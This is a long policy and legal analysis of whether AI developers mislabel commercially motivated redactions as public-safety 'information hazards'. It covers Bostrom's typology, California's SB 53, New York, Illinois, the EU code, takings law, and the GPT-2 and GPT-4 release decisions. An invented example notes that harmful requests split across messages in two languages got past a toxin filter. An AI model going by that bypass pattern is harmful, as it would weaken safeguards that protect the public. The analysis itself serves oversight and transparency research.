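# Information-hazard claims as cover for commercial confidentiality in AI disclosures

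## Redactions in AI safety documents and the reasons given for them

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish documents about the dangers of those systems, but they often redact them, removing passages from the published version while keeping the full text. Some redactions protect the public by withholding dangerous details, such as how a tester got a chatbot to help with a nerve agent, while others protect the company. A developer makes a hazard claim when it states that it is withholding something because publication would endanger public safety or security. Regulators, auditors and ordinary readers usually have to judge that claim without seeing the passage.

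### The documents, and one invented redaction

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. One example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which includes a table of capability thresholds, or levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. California law now requires frontier developers to publish a framework, as Anthropic noted when it released the one it wrote to comply.

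Developers release a system card with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. In a risk report, the developer draws on much of the same material to assess how large the risk from its models is, and gives evidence for that assessment. Anthropic commits to producing a risk report every three to six months, regardless of its release schedule, and to explaining in each one whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

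To see what a redaction does, take an invented case. A developer's internal system card contains this paragraph:

> We tested the filter that blocks requests for help with making toxins. It missed 62 of 400 harmful requests. Most of those it missed were split across several messages in two languages. We trained the filter on conversations that our own model wrote and graded, at a tenth of the cost of human graders. Until March, our framework required a miss rate below 5 percent, but it no longer sets a numerical limit. On this evidence we judge the remaining risk acceptable.

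The public gets this:

> We tested the filter that blocks requests for help making toxins. ██████████ (Withheld for public safety.) On this evidence we judge the remaining risk acceptable.

A reader of the second version can't check its conclusion. She can't tell that the filter failed on 15.5 percent of the requests, more than three times the old limit, or that there was an old limit. She also can't tell which of the four missing sentences worried the developer. Only the one about split messages in two languages would obviously help someone who wanted to make a toxin.

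Under Anthropic's policy, a risk report is "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public text "could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with our conclusions". In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many safety details are legitimately confidential and often should stay that way. But they also observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or "whether negative findings were softened or withheld".

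Developers differ in how clearly they separate their reasons for redacting. Anthropic's current policy names four grounds for redacting a risk report (legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy) and says that the list is not complete. The company promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim for a brief justification, which it warns will often be "very high-level". xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gave its reasons together in one sentence of its framework: "to protect public safety, national security, and our intellectual property, we may redact information". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that line. A few months earlier, a notice at the front of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had similarly used "sensitive content" to cover proprietary information, information useful to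 attackers and unfinished analyses. Readers cannot tell from a notice like that which reason applies to a particular redaction.

### What counts as an information hazard

The usual term for knowledge that is dangerous to spread is "information hazard". In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines it as a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition does not specify who must be harmed.

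His typology sorts the hazards in two ways, first by how the information travels. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be all a capable team needs. An attention hazard arises when someone points out dangerous knowledge that is already public, which saves an adversary from having to search for it.

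Bostrom's second classification sorts information hazards by effect, and it includes losses that a developer could itself suffer. He lists "enemy hazard", in which information strengthens someone who threatens us. He groups this with "competitiveness hazard", in which information strengthens a rival, and treats "intellectual property hazard" as a special case in which a competitor may obtain a firm's intellectual property and weaken its position. He also lists "embarrassment hazard", the risk of distress or reputational damage when embarrassing facts come out. He explicitly applies this to companies, writing that reputation and brand make up much of the value of many firms and that an embarrassment can cost them billions of dollars.

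Bostrom deliberately catalogued the ways in which true information can hurt anybody, and he declined to weigh those harms against each other or against the benefits of openness. He also says that a hazard can depend on the point of view. It may be good for the police to learn where a criminal is hiding, but it is an information hazard for the criminal. By the same reasoning, a developer faces an information hazard when a regulator finds out that its safeguards failed.

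That breadth is harmless in a philosophical catalogue but seriously misleading in a redaction notice. The invented developer could withhold its 62 misses, label the redaction "information hazard", and be correct in Bostrom's sense, since the number might well lose it customers. A reader would take the phrase to mean that the withheld information could help somebody make a toxin. She would accept the redaction because she thought it protected her, when it was protecting the company from a loss.

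Policy writers have often treated security and commercial confidentiality as separate interests. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists security, where openness may reveal vulnerabilities, separately from intellectual property and trade secrets, where openness may take away a company's competitive advantage. Bostrom also remarks near the end of his paper that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders argue for secrecy.

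From here on, "information hazard" means only a risk of harm to the public from spreading true information. A loss that falls only on the developer doesn't count, however large it is. If a published security detail helps a thief steal a model, the developer loses its product and the public faces a copy that the thief can run without safeguards, but only the harm to the public falls under this definition.

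### What a hazard claim can cover

A false or inflated hazard claim has to be hiding something else, and the candidates differ in who benefits.

The most respectable commercial reason for a redaction is to protect a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because its owner keeps it secret. In the invented passage, the trade secret is the cheap way of training the filter. The developer and its investors gain from hiding it, competitors lose, and most people would call that fair. Disclosure can do the developer real harm. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, points out that figures on how a company divides its computing power could expose its research strategy or alert rivals to a new training run well before release.

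The 62 misses are an embarrassing result. The number would be very useful to customers, insurers and regulators but of little use to a competitor. Hiding it therefore benefits the developer, particularly whoever approved the release, while the people who rely on the filter bear the risk. Charnock and colleagues openly acknowledge this motive. They note that a company may attract public or regulatory scrutiny if it admits to running its internal models with high autonomy or little human oversight. They concede that vaguer public summaries can't remove this worry, because a regulator who reads the details in private may dislike them too.

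Then there is the missing 5 percent limit, a weakened commitment. By hiding it, a developer keeps the credit that it earned with the old promise and stops paying for it. The losers are those who relied on the promise, for instance legislators who held off from regulating because voluntary rules looked strict enough. (Bostrom's typology includes a "commitment hazard", but he means something different: the risk that learning a fact will make one less able to commit credibly to a course of action.)

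Developers can also weaken a commitment openly, and Anthropic's policy begins by describing one such change. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause by themselves, the least careful ones set the pace. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI notes that Anthropic makes it clear that these are "no hard commitments". Developers do not always disclose changes this clearly. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study that compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, found that a reader could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developer's own account of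 them, and that these undisclosed changes tended to loosen the frameworks. The study makes no claim about why the developers did not disclose them.

A developer might cite public safety to hide an embarrassing result or a weakened commitment because it has no respectable reason to give for withholding either. It could openly label a trade secret as one, but readers would then start to weigh the company's profits against their own interest in knowing. If the label is "public safety", they are more likely to assume that the developer has already done the weighing on their behalf. A hazard claim also makes follow-up questions awkward, since the developer can answer that explaining the danger would spread it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of conduct for researchers that includes a procedure for adjudicating information-hazard claims. Some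 such procedure seems necessary if the parties can't safely argue the point in public.

Developers also have a reason to avoid claiming a hazard, because the claim admits that their model or its safeguards contain something dangerous, which is bad publicity. And they do use the commercial label. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic had marked four of five redactions as intellectual property. Developers have an incentive to prefer a safety label, but that does not show that any given developer has acted on it.

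### Why one passage can help both an attacker and a competitor

Redactions are hard to sort by reason because the same sentence is often both dangerous and commercially valuable. When a developer filters training data, for example, it may remove documents on making pathogens more contagious so that the model never learns from them. A full description of the filtering would give the sources the developer searched, the program that scored each document, the score at which a document was removed, and the share of the data removed. An attacker could use this description to work out what the model is missing and which texts to restore in further training. A competitor could use it to learn how to remove the dangerous material without making the model worse at ordinary biology, which may have taken the developer months of failed attempts to work out.

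The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security together as legitimate reasons for saying little about training data, but notes that this makes it harder for researchers and auditors to judge how the data affects safety. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers report how they build models, including how they curate and filter data, only to governments. Developers would report risks and safeguards to other developers and independent experts as well. Kolt and colleagues admit that separating the two categories, as their scheme requires, is "not straightforward". Their example is alignment techniques, the methods used to make a model behave as intended, which count as both a capability of the model and a protection against risk.

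The overlap between hazardous and commercially sensitive information is smaller than a fully redacted paragraph suggests. Saying that a developer filters out pathogen research reveals very little of use to anyone. Competitors would want to know what the filter cost, while attackers would be far more interested in a list of the phrases that got past it. Charnock and colleagues think that publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to trusted third parties would resolve most of the conflict. If they are right, a developer that redacts the entire paragraph is withholding more than the overlap requires, and it should explain why it redacted so much as well as why it redacted anything.

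### Pretext, mixed motives and over-caution

A mixed-motive redaction is one where the withheld text poses a genuine hazard and the developer also has a commercial or reputational interest in withholding it. Such a redaction isn't necessarily wrong. A developer can withhold a dangerous passage to protect the public and also be pleased that its rivals can't read it.

A stated reason for withholding a passage is a pretext if it is not the developer's actual reason. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that publication would not have hurt the company's finances or reputation. If the developer would still have withheld the passage, the danger was a real reason and the commercial benefit was a side effect. If it would have published the passage, the safety reason was a pretext, even if the passage was somewhat dangerous. Pretext is hard to detect because a hazard can be real without being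 the motive for the redaction.

A redaction made from honest over-caution looks the same as one made to protect commercial secrets. In the honest case, the person redacting believes in the hazard but overestimates it. Publishing something dangerous could end that person's career, while withholding something harmless will probably go unnoticed. Pointing out that the information is already public doesn't always refute the hazard claim, because repeating a known fact can direct an adversary to it, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard. This is a serious argument, but it is also very convenient for anyone who would rather not publish.

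To tell these cases apart with confidence, a reviewer would need drafts, emails and testimony from the people involved, which reviewers rarely get. There may also be no single intent. For example, a safety researcher might mark a passage as dangerous and a lawyer might welcome its removal for commercial reasons, but the company states only one reason. Reviewers therefore mostly judge the narrower question of whether the stated reason fits the text. *Silent Revision* similarly treats silence about a change as an observable property of the public record.

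In the invented passage, "public safety" fits as a reason for redacting the sentence about split messages in two languages. It fits the 62 misses less well, although the developer could argue that a high miss rate would encourage attackers to try. It does not fit the savings on human graders or the abandoned 5 percent limit. A reviewer can judge this without knowing the company's motives, but only by reading the full text.

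## What the law lets a developer withhold and makes it explain

Developers wrote their own rules for redaction until September 2025, when California enacted a law that lists the permitted reasons and requires developers to explain their redactions. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same rule in nearly the same words. All three states accept both public safety and trade secrets as reasons. None of the statutes automatically gives officials the unredacted text, so nobody in government routinely checks whether the stated reason is the true one. In the European Union, by contrast, the regulator gets nearly everything from developers that sign the EU's code of practice, and the public gets a summary.

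### California's rule, clause by clause

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers "frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a transparency report with every new model, and a system card can serve as that report. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and include in their transparency reports a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

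Section 22757.12(f) of the Business and Professions Code lets a developer make redactions that are "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security. The developer may also redact to comply with federal or state law.

Unlike the list in Anthropic's policy, that list is closed. It does not cover embarrassment or confidential business information that falls short of a trade secret. It also gives public safety no more weight than trade secrets, so a developer with a real trade secret gains no legal advantage by calling it a hazard. In the invented passage from the previous section, the cheap way of training the filter could qualify as a trade secret, but the abandoned 5 percent limit does not fit anything on the list. If the limit was in the developer's published framework, it was already public, and SB 53 separately requires a large developer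 to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

The legislature did not define "necessary". On a strict reading, a developer may redact a passage only if publishing it would do real damage and no smaller cut would prevent that damage, so it could not black out a paragraph to hide one sentence. On a loose reading, "necessary" means useful. The loose reading has a long history in American law, going back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court read the word in the Constitution to include what is merely convenient. The strict reading fits SB 53 better, because a generous exception to the duty to publish would work against the act's purpose. The legislature declared in its findings that it meant "to create more transparency", and it told courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes.

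Even on the strict reading, the public-safety ground is broad. It sets no minimum size of harm, so a developer need not show that the passage could contribute to a catastrophe. The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes danger from information in a model's outputs that people can readily find elsewhere, but the redaction rule has no such exclusion, so a developer can still claim an attention hazard over a fact that is already public.

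A developer can sometimes avoid the rule altogether by writing less. The transparency report has to contain only summaries of risk assessments, and a detail that never made it into a summary is not a redaction. Nobody has to explain its absence. The rule also applies only to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the section, which may leave out a risk report that it publishes voluntarily. (If the developer's framework promises such reports and promises to explain their redactions, a large developer must keep that promise, because SB 53 obliges it to comply with its own framework.)

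### The duty to explain, and its exception

A developer that redacts must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. The two words ask for different things. The character of a redaction is the kind of material that the developer removed, and the justification is why removal was necessary. "Withheld for public safety" offers a justification, of a thin sort, and leaves out the character. The invented developer could have written this:

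> We removed one sentence describing a method of getting harmful requests past the filter, to protect public safety. We removed another describing how we trained the filter, because that is a trade secret.

The two lines would let a reader ask why the other two sentences are missing, and neither would help an attacker or a competitor much.

A developer must describe what it redacts only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception is reasonable because a description can reveal the secret. Suppose a filter fails to recognise one common laboratory chemical. A notice that read "name of a common chemical that our filter misses" would send attackers looking for it. But the developer applies the exception itself, and can cite the same alleged danger to justify both the redaction and its failure to describe it.

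Still, the phrase "to the extent" limits how much a developer must explain without removing the duty to explain. A developer that cannot safely describe a passage in detail can nearly always state which ground it relies on, and usually the general subject too. The statute also refers to "the redaction" in the singular, which suggests that each redaction needs its own explanation. But it does not expressly require an itemised justification, so a developer could argue that one notice at the front of a document is enough. That argument is weak if the notice only lists several possible reasons, as xAI's did, because such a notice does not justify any particular redaction.

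Finally, the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years, though the statute does not specify when the five years begin. This clause covers only the redacted text, so it does not require the developer to keep drafts and emails that could show pretext. Retention still allows anyone with the power to obtain the text to compare it later with the stated reason for redacting it.

### Whether a false redaction label breaks the law

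SB 53 bans a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. Neither ban mentions redaction, and whether they cover a false reason given for a redaction depends on what was redacted.

The label "withheld for public safety" over the sentence on training costs is false, but it is hard to call it a statement about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could argue that deciding what to publish is part of managing that risk. The developer would answer that the label described the document rather than any danger, and it might well win.

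The case is stronger if the same label covers the 62 misses. Readers of the public version then learn that the developer tested its toxin filter and judged the remaining risk acceptable, but they don't see the bad result. This could mislead them about how the developer manages a chemical-weapons risk, even if every remaining word is true. If the label covers the abandoned limit, the ban on misleading statements about the framework could apply, but only if omitting that text made the developer's account of its compliance misleading.

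The bans do not apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that "was reasonable under the circumstances". An employee who sincerely overestimates a danger acts in good faith, but the exception does not cover the statement if no reasonable person would have seen the danger. Redactions made for both safety and commercial reasons mostly fall outside the bans. If the passage really is hazardous, "withheld for public safety" is true, and the attorney general would have to argue that omitting the commercial motive made it misleading.

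The penalty section, 22757.15, offers a more direct route, because it lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty from a large developer that fails to publish "a compliant document". If a redaction was unnecessary, or its justification false, the document arguably does not comply. The attorney general would then not need to show that the label was a statement about catastrophic risk, and the good-faith exception would not apply, because it covers only the subdivision on false statements. A developer would presumably reply that "compliant" refers to the required contents and not to the redactions. The act does not settle this. Smaller frontier developers face little risk either way, because the redaction rule binds them but the penalty section names only large developers.

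### Who in California can demand the full text

SB 53 does not entitle any official to see the unredacted version of a published document. California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of large developers' assessments of the risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature exempted both from public-records requests. It did not require developers to file their full frameworks through the same confidential channel, though it could have.

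The attorney general may still be able to obtain the redacted text. SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies intact, and California's Government Code, from section 11180 on, gives general investigative and subpoena powers to the attorney general. If the attorney general sues, ordinary pre-trial discovery also applies. But an attorney general normally needs some reason to open an investigation, and a redaction with a false but convincing justification doesn't provide one.

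An employee might reveal why a result was redacted. SB 53 protects "covered employees" who tell the attorney general that their company has broken the act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes the researcher who ran the filter test. The lawyer or press officer who blacked out the result would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which may protect them.

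### New York dropped the attorney general's access

New York's RAISE Act had gone further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Two law firms described the original version of the RAISE Act differently. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reported that developers had to make unredacted safety protocols available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reported that the version submitted to those two offices could be redacted. Both can be right, because the 2025 bill appears to have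 required developers to send officials the redacted copy automatically and give them access to the fuller one on request.

The amendment removed this. The January 2026 print of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the whole 2025 article with one modelled on SB 53. The new article has California's grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period. It gives no official the unredacted text, even on request. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same redaction rule in the law as signed. The earlier retention period was longer. As Skadden noted, a developer had to keep the full protocol for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years.

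Regulation could restore some of the lost access. The amendment creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to administer the act, which may consider further reporting requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The New York State Senate did not specify whether these copies would be complete. Requiring complete copies would be the simplest way to restore what the amendment removed, but developers would probably contest such a rule by pointing out that the legislature chose to remove the earlier clause.

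### Illinois gives the full text to an auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315 and became law in July 2026, repeats the same redaction rule. It also requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out that California and New York have no equivalent duty.

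The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted version of everything it published under the act. As precautions, it may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, take no notes and keep what it learns confidential. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

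The auditor's report must assess whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10 of the act, which includes the redaction rule. So, at least on paper, the auditor must assess whether the redactions were necessary and the explanations adequate. This is the only place in the three state laws where someone outside the company must be able to compare a hazard claim with the redacted text. It is unclear how closely auditors will check, because "substantially" leaves them room to overlook a few bad redactions.

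Within 30 days, the developer publishes the auditor's report "with appropriate redactions" and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* is therefore right that officials are sent only the redacted report. They may ask for access to the report, but the act grants it "with redactions, upon request", within the limits of the ordinary redaction rule, so asking does not get them a better version. If an auditor concluded that a developer had mislabelled a redaction, the developer could redact part of that conclusion before the attorney general read it. The developer would need a lawful ground, but it would again be the first to judge whether it had one.

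The Illinois General Assembly exempted from freedom-of-information requests "any unredacted version" of the audit report that the agency or the attorney general holds, but the exemption does not give officials a right to receive one. The drafters evidently thought that officials might have an unredacted copy, perhaps because a developer volunteered it or an investigation turned it up. The clause may also be left over from an earlier draft, since the same list of exemptions refers to employee reports under section 30, although the whistleblower provisions are in section 20.

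### The European Union separates the regulator's copy from the public's

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories give the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models, their unredacted safety framework and a model report, which contains much of what a system card and a risk report would. They may redact the model report only where national security law requires it, so they cannot withhold a passage from the AI Office because it reveals a trade secret or poses a danger to the public.

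The public gets much less, because signatories need only publish summaries of both documents, and only if and as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything from these summaries that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The ground for removing commercial information is looser than California's "trade secrets". Unlike SB 53, the code does not require signatories to tell readers what they removed or why.

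A developer that does not sign still has duties under the AI Act itself. It must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, and the Commission can demand that documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. A developer that responds with misleading information risks a fine.

Article 78 of the act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets, source code and information that bears on public or national security. Authorities may request only what they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it when they no longer need it. These protections take away a developer's best excuse for not showing the regulator the full text, although Article 78 is sometimes mistaken for permission to redact.

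But it leaves outsiders dependent on the regulator. People in the EU can ask the Commission for documents under the general access rules of Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, but if disclosure would harm only a company's commercial interests, it must still release the document when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A developer that wants to keep its text from the public is therefore better off if the Commission accepts a security reason rather than a commercial one. The Commission still makes that decision itself, and it can read the passage first.

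| | Permitted grounds | Explanation owed to the public | Who sees the full text | Who can contest a redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, legal compliance | Character and justification, as far as the concern allows | No one outside by right under the act | Attorney general, by suing a large developer |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | No one outside by right; the new office may require frameworks by regulation | Attorney general, by suing a large developer |
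| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Independent auditor, from 2028 | Attorney general, by suing a large developer; the auditor can report a breach |
| EU, Code of Practice and AI Act | For the public version: effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | None under the code | AI Office, except where national security law forbids it | Commission; outsiders can only request documents that it holds |

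Members of the public have no right to sue over a redaction under the New York or Illinois acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the penalty. Proposals to have an independent body rule on disputed redactions would change this.

### What the US Constitution protects

The Fifth Amendment gives American legislators a reason to let developers redact trade secrets. It bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying for it, and a trade secret is property that publication destroys.

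The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and Congress had allowed the agency to publish some of the data and to use it when judging competitors' applications. The Supreme Court's ruling depended on when the data was submitted. Between 1972 and 1978, federal law guaranteed confidentiality for submissions that the company marked as trade secrets. Monsanto had reasonably relied on that guarantee, so publishing those submissions could be a taking. From late 1978, the law openly allowed publication. A company that submitted data after that knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell, so it could not reasonably expect confidentiality. Even for the protected years, the Court held that Monsanto could claim compensation but could not block publication.

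The Court explained in a footnote to the judgment that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an edge over competitors. If published data show that a product has harmful side effects and customers stop buying it, the company has lost money, but the government has not taken a trade secret. By that reasoning, to claim a property right in the secrecy of its 62 misses, a developer would have to show that competitors could use the number, not merely that it would scare customers away.

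*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows how far the protection can extend. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state the closely guarded ingredient list for each brand, in order of weight, and allowed the state to publish the lists if that could reduce risks to public health. A divided federal appeals court struck the law down as a taking. The lead opinion distinguished *Monsanto* because Massachusetts gave the companies no special benefit in exchange for their secrets, only permission to keep selling a lawful product. It also found the health benefit speculative, since the state had to show only that publication might help.

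An AI developer would cite *Philip Morris*, because a summary of training methods resembles a cigarette recipe more than a pesticide safety test, and California does not license developers to sell models. A state would cite *Monsanto*, with some support from *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). The Supreme Court held in *Horne* that selling raisins is not a special government benefit, but it distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products and information on their hazards. Test results about chemical weapons seem to be information of that kind, while the recipe for a training dataset might not be. *Philip Morris* also does not bind courts in California, because it comes from a different federal circuit.

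All of these disputes were about publishing a secret or giving it to competitors. They do not suggest that a state would have to pay a company merely for reading its trade secrets in confidence. A legislature would thus face a much smaller constitutional obstacle if it wanted an official to inspect redacted text than if it wanted to publish that text. This makes New York's retreat look more like a political choice than a legal necessity.

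The current test of these limits concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. Unlike SB 53, it gives developers no general right to redact trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the company argues that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic had by then published their summaries, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This makes it harder to believe that every possible summary would reveal something valuable, although xAI's secrets may differ from theirs.

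In March 2026 a federal district court denied xAI a preliminary injunction that would have suspended the law while the case proceeds. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the judge accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and could bring the case. But he found its takings claim too abstract, because xAI had to show that the particular information it would be forced to publish qualified as a trade secret, and a general assertion was not enough. A sceptical reader would demand the same specificity of any redaction notice. The judge did not finally decide whether the law is constitutional, so AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

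xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported in May. Outside groups filed briefs in support of transparency in July, among them the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). According to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), the court's opinion should come later in 2026. A win for xAI would not directly touch SB 53, where a developer can already black out a genuine trade secret, but it would probably discourage legislatures from writing disclosure laws without that option.

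## Safety and competition as reasons in past AI disclosures

AI developers cited safety as a reason for secrecy years before these laws required them to give reasons. In four prominent cases between 2019 and 2026, a developer withheld a whole model, the details of how it built one, or the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. These are larger omissions than a redacted passage in a report, but the cases still help with judging redactions because the developers had much the same mix of motives and outsiders have since learned something about whether the dangers were real.

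### GPT-2 (2019)

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects. The company released a technical paper and a version about 8 percent of the full size, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI gave misuse as its reason for withholding the full GPT-2 model. It warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, so it expected to gain little more than time for discussion.

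OpenAI had no product built on GPT-2 to protect and had published the method, but it could benefit from publicity. By March 2019 it had set up a "capped profit" arm that could take outside investment, according to an article quoted on Slashdot. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. IEEE Spectrum quoted the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, who thought the technology "perfectly ordinary". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that many machine-learning researchers saw the decision as deliberate hype, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the caution. The timing of the new company hints at a commercial motive, but OpenAI would have wanted investors' attention whether or not it believed its own warning.

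OpenAI then released the model in stages, with 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, it gave four research institutions access to study misuse, detection and bias. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It also reported a survey in which people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk.

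The same announcement also reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had further trained GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. This showed that extremists could misuse the model. OpenAI had not found anyone doing so, but it might have missed it. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI mainly monitored public websites and forums, and groups backed by governments are much harder to observe. Solaiman and colleagues did find people discussing misuse early on, which they attributed to media coverage of the original announcement. OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest that it feared, an effect Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

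Despite the delay, a group at Brown University had published a similar model by August. A student in Munich also built a copy but decided not to release it after talking to other researchers. Vanya Cohen, one of the Brown group, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI's secrecy did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow copying, because such models are the best tools for detecting their own output (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). In the same article, Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a model in stages, praised the gradual process but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

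A comparable model was therefore public for a couple of months before OpenAI reported that it still saw no misuse. This is weak evidence that OpenAI overestimated the danger, and little evidence that it invented the danger. If OpenAI had wanted only headlines, it could have stopped in February. Instead, it negotiated legal agreements with its research partners, monitored forums and built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. Honest over-caution, with some welcome publicity, explains this record better than pretext does.

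### GPT-4 (2023)

Four years later, OpenAI sold access to GPT-4 but withheld nearly everything about how it made the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) discloses that the model uses the standard Transformer design, was trained on public and licensed data, and was then refined using human feedback. It omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing used, how the dataset was built, and the training method.

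OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding details. It did not say which reason applied to which detail, or whether either reason alone would have been enough.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, discussed why the company had withheld details of GPT-4 in an interview with The Verge a day after the model's launch (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to develop, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to matter more as models became capable of greater harm. Someone who read only the technical report would probably have given the two reasons equal weight or put safety first.

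By then OpenAI had a large commercial interest, having taken billions of dollars in investment, mainly from Microsoft. Vincent also raised legal liability for training on copyrighted work as a possible motive, which the report did not mention. Sutskever answered that training data is technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the data contained no pirated material. His silence does not show that it did, but worry about lawsuits would have given OpenAI a third reason to say nothing.

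Some critics would have accepted the secrecy if OpenAI had been candid about it. Fortune (2023) quoted a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who did not mind the missing technical details but thought that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI". But Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what went into the training data to tell where the model is likely to fail. Sutskever conceded that wider study of models would help people make them safer. OpenAI had given some academics access to its systems for that purpose, and it promised to share further technical details with third parties who could advise it on how much to publish.

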